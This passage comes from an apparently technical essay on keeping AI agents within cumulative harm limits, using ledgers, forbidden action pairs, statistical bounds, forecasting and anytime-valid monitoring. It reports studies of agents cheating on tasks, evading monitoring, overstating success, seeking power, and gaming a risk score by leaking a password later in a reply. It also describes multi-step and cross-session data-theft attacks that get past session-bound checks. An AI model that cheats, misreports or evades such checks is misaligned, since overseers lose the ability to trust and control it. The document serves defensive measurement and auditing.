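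More memory might not solve these problems. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can recite a limit correctly and still not follow it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes models that sometimes completely lost track of a simulated vending-machine business they were running, and these failures had no clear link to how full their context was. Memory also adds risks. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, permissions stored in an agent's memory can gradually broaden or leak from one user to another, which doesn't happen when permissions reset after each task.

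A company can't solve the counting problem by making episodes longer, because an agent that carries on for weeks has a record of its spending but is more likely to overlook or lose the limit. An agent that starts afresh reads its limit in a short conversation but doesn't know what it has already spent. A ledger lets the company keep episodes short and still have the total. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes the same approach to a physical limit. Its software stores the position of an obstacle outside the conversation and checks the robot arm's route before the arm moves.

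### Rules that forbid combinations of actions

A ledger can record actions as well as sums. *Bounded Agents* keeps a list of actions outside the model to enforce rules such as "no session may both read confidential files and send messages outside the company". Before each action, the software compares the action's type with those already on the list and refuses the action if it would form a forbidden pair with any of them.

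*Bounded Agents* proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a forbidden outcome. The proof is short. Suppose some sequence did produce one, and the outcome requires a forbidden pair. When the agent requested the second action of that pair, the first was already on the list, so the software would have refused. Besides admitting one action at a time, the proof requires two things:

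- The rules cover every forbidden outcome, with at least one pair that the outcome can't do without.
- The rules stay the same throughout the session.

The first is the hardest to meet. On 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, the complete rules blocked every theft, but with just one of the pairs missing, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. Pairs also miss a three-step theft in which an agent reads a secret, writes it to an ordinary file and sends that file to a colleague. The system handles this with rules about longer sequences. It can't prevent harm from a single permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's attacks of that kind succeeded.

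The rules also lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the most sensitive actions and by 13.9 points when nobody did. Speed was not a problem, since 99% of checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond, not counting any network delay.

The list covers only one session, so the proof does too. In one of the study's tests, the system let an attacker read a file in one session and send it in another. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which tracks sensitive data across a fleet of agents, also keeps its records only for a bounded session. Starting each session with an empty list isn't justified, because saved notes carry over from the session before.

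If the shop kept one permanent list for all its sessions, the proof would cover them all, but once any run had read a confidential file, no run could ever send an outside message again. Permanent rules therefore have to be narrower. A rule such as "After any run reads Alice's file, no run may message any outsider except Alice" can stay in force for years without stopping the shop's other work. To enforce it, the software has to record whose file each run opened as well as the type of action.

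### Linking episodes to accounts

A ledger can enforce a total only if it charges each episode to the right account. How hard this is depends on whose total it is:

| Total kept for | What the software has to recognise | If customers can change identity |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | That its own agent acted | The limit holds |
| The person whose record the agent opens | Which record it is | The limit holds, but a stranger may use it up |
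| The customer who asks | Who is asking | Each new identity gets a new budget |

Alice's limit on disclosure therefore works without knowing who is asking about her, because every opening of her record counts. The limit of $200 a month per customer requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Someone with ten email addresses can collect $2,000, and two flatmates who share a delivery address may find that one has spent the other's allowance. Merging accounts on weaker evidence reduces the first error and increases the second.

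The link to an account also has to come from outside the conversation. If the agent picks the account from a name the customer types, anyone can have a refund counted against somebody else's total. A login or an order number that the software checks is safer. When an agent hands work to a helper, the helper should inherit the account and have no way to choose another.

For some harms, better monitoring can't make up for being unable to link a person's requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if people can spread requests over identities a service can't connect, and can retry after a refusal, no monitor given only the requests can reliably limit what they obtain in total without also refusing many honest users. They add that stronger identification lessens the problem but reduces access and privacy.

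Checking passports or bank cards makes extra identities harder to get, but it excludes people who have neither and deters some who have good reason to ask anonymously, such as a patient with an embarrassing question. It also turns the ledger into a record of who asked for what, which is worth stealing. The shop can limit this risk by storing totals instead of conversations and deleting them when the period ends, but with a lifetime budget it has to keep the totals for as long as the customer might return.

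Before it asks for more identification, the shop should check whether it can tie the limit to something other than the customer's identity. If it never refunds more than the price of an order, a thief gains nothing from a new email address without a new order. If the shop has nothing else to tie the limit to, false identities are profitable only if a new account's allowance is worth more than the account costs to open. The shop can start new accounts with a small allowance and raise it as they build a history of real purchases.

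The shop can also put all unidentified customers on one shared budget of, say, $500 a day, so that someone with a thousand identities gets at most $500 a day. That person can still use up the budget before honest unidentified customers get anything, but those customers can turn to the shop's staff, and identified customers keep their own budgets. For refunds, this is better than demanding a passport from everyone. It works poorly for dangerous knowledge, where letting even one person collect all the pieces may be unacceptable. In that case, a company has to require strong identification or withhold one essential piece from everyone.

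## Check that the total stayed within the limit

The ledger adds up estimates of harm, and the shop bases its estimate for disclosure on tests of single conversations. If the true rate is higher than the estimate, the ledger can show a total within the limit while the real total is far above it. Tests before release are rarely large enough to rule this out, so the shop also has to monitor the agent in use and compare the harm it finds with the harm recorded in the ledger.

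### What a clean test supports

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no disclosure. If the true disclosure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. After n tests with no disclosure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected violations this allows in a million episodes |
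|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The third row roughly matches the size of a large current test. OpenAI compared its GPT-6 Astra model with an earlier one in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The test found misbehaviour, but even if it had found no violations, the true rate could still have been as high as 55 in a million episodes.

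The last row supports at most one *expected* violation in a million. To support a chance under 5% of even one violation, the shop needs about 58 million clean tests. If one violation occurs during testing, the shop needs about 4.7 million tests instead of three million to support an expected one in a million.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that whoever checks them notices every violation. Running 300 scenarios ten times each gives much less information about new situations than running 3,000 different scenarios. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. If a monitor catches only half of all disclosures, 3,000 tests with no detected disclosures support an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

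The test also has a 5% chance of giving a bound below the true rate. If that happens, every charge based on that test is too low, and the error doesn't average out over more conversations.

### From a published rate to many runs

Published safety tests usually give a rate per run. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete a task. In December 2026, it gave a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model. If runs were independent and each had this chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be

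1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

in 100 runs, and 99.97% in 1,000.

This is only an illustration, because 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. Suppose the model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which also averages 0.8%. A company whose work resembles that scenario would almost certainly see cheating within 100 runs, while one whose work resembles the others would see none. If a company picks one of the 25 scenarios at random and runs it 100 times, the chance of any cheating is only about 4%. The illustration also assumes that runs are independent, which isn't true when agents share a fault or, as Vaid found, copy one another's cheating.

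The rates are also uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one cheat is 11% at the bottom of that interval and 56% at the top.

An agent's instructions can change its rate more than this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The strictest instructions against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A rate measured under one set of instructions is therefore a poor estimate of how much to count against the limit for an agent that runs under another.

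Rates from real use avoid the problem of invented scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%. A company with similar work could start from these figures but would still need to check its own sessions.

### Forecasts from small tests

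A test can reveal more if it measures how close each episode came to a violation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.01% will almost always look safe if the tester samples one reply, but its p can be compared with those of other queries.

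The method converts p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions. The method then fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries.

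On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 conversations. The riskiest one in a hundred has a disclosure probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest one in a thousand reaches one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies the same factor again at each step:

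| Conversations | Disclosure probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast probabilities for all million conversations add up to about 1.3 expected disclosures. Multiplying the average probability in the test by a million gives only about 0.2, because most of the risk comes from conversations too rare to appear in the test.

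Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to get a harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, would lead it to choose actions such as seeking power. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

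These errors are too large for a forecast to be recorded in a ledger as an amount counted against the limit, but a forecast can still warn a company that a test that found no problems is misleading. The experiments also covered only deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with the same kind of requests in both.

That last condition matters most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into random noise, curvature in what should be a straight line, and kinds of input missing from the test. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, curvature can push it either way, and missing kinds of input make it too low. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance that a reply begins with an offensive word.

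The shop would have this problem if one conversation in 100,000 included an email with hostile instructions. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss such emails 99% of the time, and a trend line fitted to the ordinary conversations would contain no information about them.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, and penalise the model for the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model guards a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password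 later in its reply. They checked longer replies for this and found no leaks.

Other researchers estimate the probability of rare failures by making those failures more common in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing why one reply per request is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was tried 10,000 times.

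Their remedy is *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful replies 40% of the time, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.4/4,000, or 0.01%. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. But it requires access to the model's internals, and rewording a request could change the risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

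Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, don't need access because they approach the rare event in stages. For example, they find the prompts with the longest 10% of replies, generate more prompts like those, take the longest 10% again, and multiply the shares. With two such stages and a final share of 20%, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. They used this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

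A company can build tests from records of earlier use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method that takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and checks it. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the method's estimates of how often a behaviour occurs were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by about 10 in the worst cases. The method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so up to five cases per million messages could go undetected.

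The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), proposes that developers publish expected rates before release and compare them with the rates users encounter. It finds that agents that use tools are the hardest case, because a tester may have to reconstruct the files and accounts as they were at the time. For the shop, that means recreating the customer database as it was on the day of each old conversation.

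### Monitoring that stays valid however often you look

After release, the shop can count real disclosures, but it has to decide when a count is high enough to act on. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the shop runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the shop tests each of 20 months separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If it tests one growing total 20 times, the chance is lower, about 25% for data that follow a bell curve, because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. But the chance keeps rising towards 100% if the shop keeps testing.

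Checking repeatedly can also give false reassurance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent once the number looks good enough. The team is in effect waiting for a lucky reading, like the adversary who stops when the privacy loss is unusually high.

An *e-process* avoids both problems. It is a running score that starts at 1 and, as long as the limit holds, does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the privacy filter, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The shop can check the score after every conversation and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

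To test whether the disclosure rate is at most 0.1%, the shop might bet that it is really 0.5%. Each disclosure multiplies the score by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. At a true rate of exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1,

and at any lower rate it is below 1. Suppose disclosures occur in conversations 150, 400 and 430:

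| After conversation | Disclosures so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 400 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 430 | 3 | 22.5 |

The third disclosure triggers the alarm. This works even if the conversations are not independent, as long as each one has at most a 0.1% chance of a disclosure, whatever happened in earlier conversations.

The choice of bet determines what the monitor can detect. If the true rate is 0.5%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 740 conversations. If it is 0.2%, twice the limit, the score tends to shrink and may never raise an alarm. The shop can divide its starting money among several bets, such as 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%, and monitor the total. This detects more kinds of failure but takes somewhat longer to detect each one.

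A score below 20 doesn't show that the agent is within its limit. To show that, the shop has to bet the other way, that the rate is lower than 0.1%. If it bets on 0.02%, the score reaches 20 after about 3,740 clean conversations, and each disclosure adds about 2,010 to the number required. The ordinary test needs only 3,000 clean conversations, but the shop has to choose that number in advance. With the bet, it can stop whenever the score reaches 20.

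A *confidence sequence* gives a range for the rate that is valid at every moment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate lies within the range after every single conversation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, which adds and subtracts

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

from the observed rate after n observations. The values of δₙ add up to δ over all n, so by the union bound, the chance of ever being wrong is at most δ. After 3,000 conversations with δ = 5%, the margin is 5.8 percentage points. That is good enough for an agent that succeeds about half the time but useless for a disclosure limit of 0.1%. Rare harm needs a method designed for small rates, such as the bets above.

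Testing a limit rather than an exact prediction also helps the shop avoid alarms about harmless differences. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model estimated from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm that goes off at any difference from it is uninformative. If the shop predicted a rate of exactly 0.05% and the true rate was 0.04%, a sensitive enough monitor would eventually raise an alarm, even though the difference is harmless.

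### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether the shop kept its promise about disclosures needs more than a low rate from a test:

| Ask for | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of account | Each person whose record the agent can open, per year | Each session, or each account that anyone can open |
| The combination rule | The sum of the disclosure risks, with a maximum | A rate per conversation, with no limit on conversations |
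| The source of charges | An upper bound from recent conversations, with the number of tests | The agent's own estimate, or an average from a public benchmark |
| Refusals and exceptions | Every one, with the time, the reason and who approved it | No refusals at all |
| Booked and realised harm | Both totals, from separate records | Only the booked total |

A ledger without refusals may mean that the budget was generous, or that the software never blocks anything. The auditor can find out which by submitting a test request that exceeds the budget, and then two simultaneous requests that each fit within the budget but together exceed it. Many refusals for one customer may mean that someone is using up that customer's budget on purpose. The auditor should also check that the total includes exceptions.

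The ledger also has to be complete. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a ledger that software can only add to and that shows any tampering. This protects existing entries but can't reveal an action that was never recorded. For refunds, the auditor should therefore compare the ledger with the payment company's statement. A payment that appears only in the statement shows that the agent can make payments without the ledger recording them.

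Comparing booked harm with realised harm is the main way to discover charges that are too low. Suppose the shop held 12,000 conversations in a year at a charge of 0.1% each, so it booked 12 expected disclosures, and its staff found three. The charges may have been too high, or the staff may have missed most of the disclosures. To tell which, the auditor can plant 20 fake disclosures in the records that the staff check. If the staff find five of the fakes, they catch about a quarter of disclosures, so the three real ones they found suggest a total of about 12, which matches the number booked. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three real cases.

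The e-process can make the same comparison continuously, even when conversations have different charges. If conversation i has charge pᵢ, a disclosure multiplies the score by 5, and a clean conversation multiplies it by (1 − 5pᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ). This requires that no charge exceed 20%. An alarm is evidence that some charges were too low. The shop has to set each charge before the conversation starts, and should update the score for a conversation only after staff have had time to discover any disclosure.

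An auditor can't confirm that Alice's risk stayed within her 1% limit by watching only Alice, because she will probably suffer no disclosure even if her risk is 10%. The auditor has to count disclosures across many customers. If 10,000 people each have a risk of at most 1% a year, disclosures should affect at most about 100 of them in a year. But 100 people could also be affected if 200 customers each had a 50% risk and everyone else had none. The auditor should therefore check separately each group whose risk may differ, such as customers with long order histories, people who appear in other customers' orders, and anyone whose record the agent opened unusually often.
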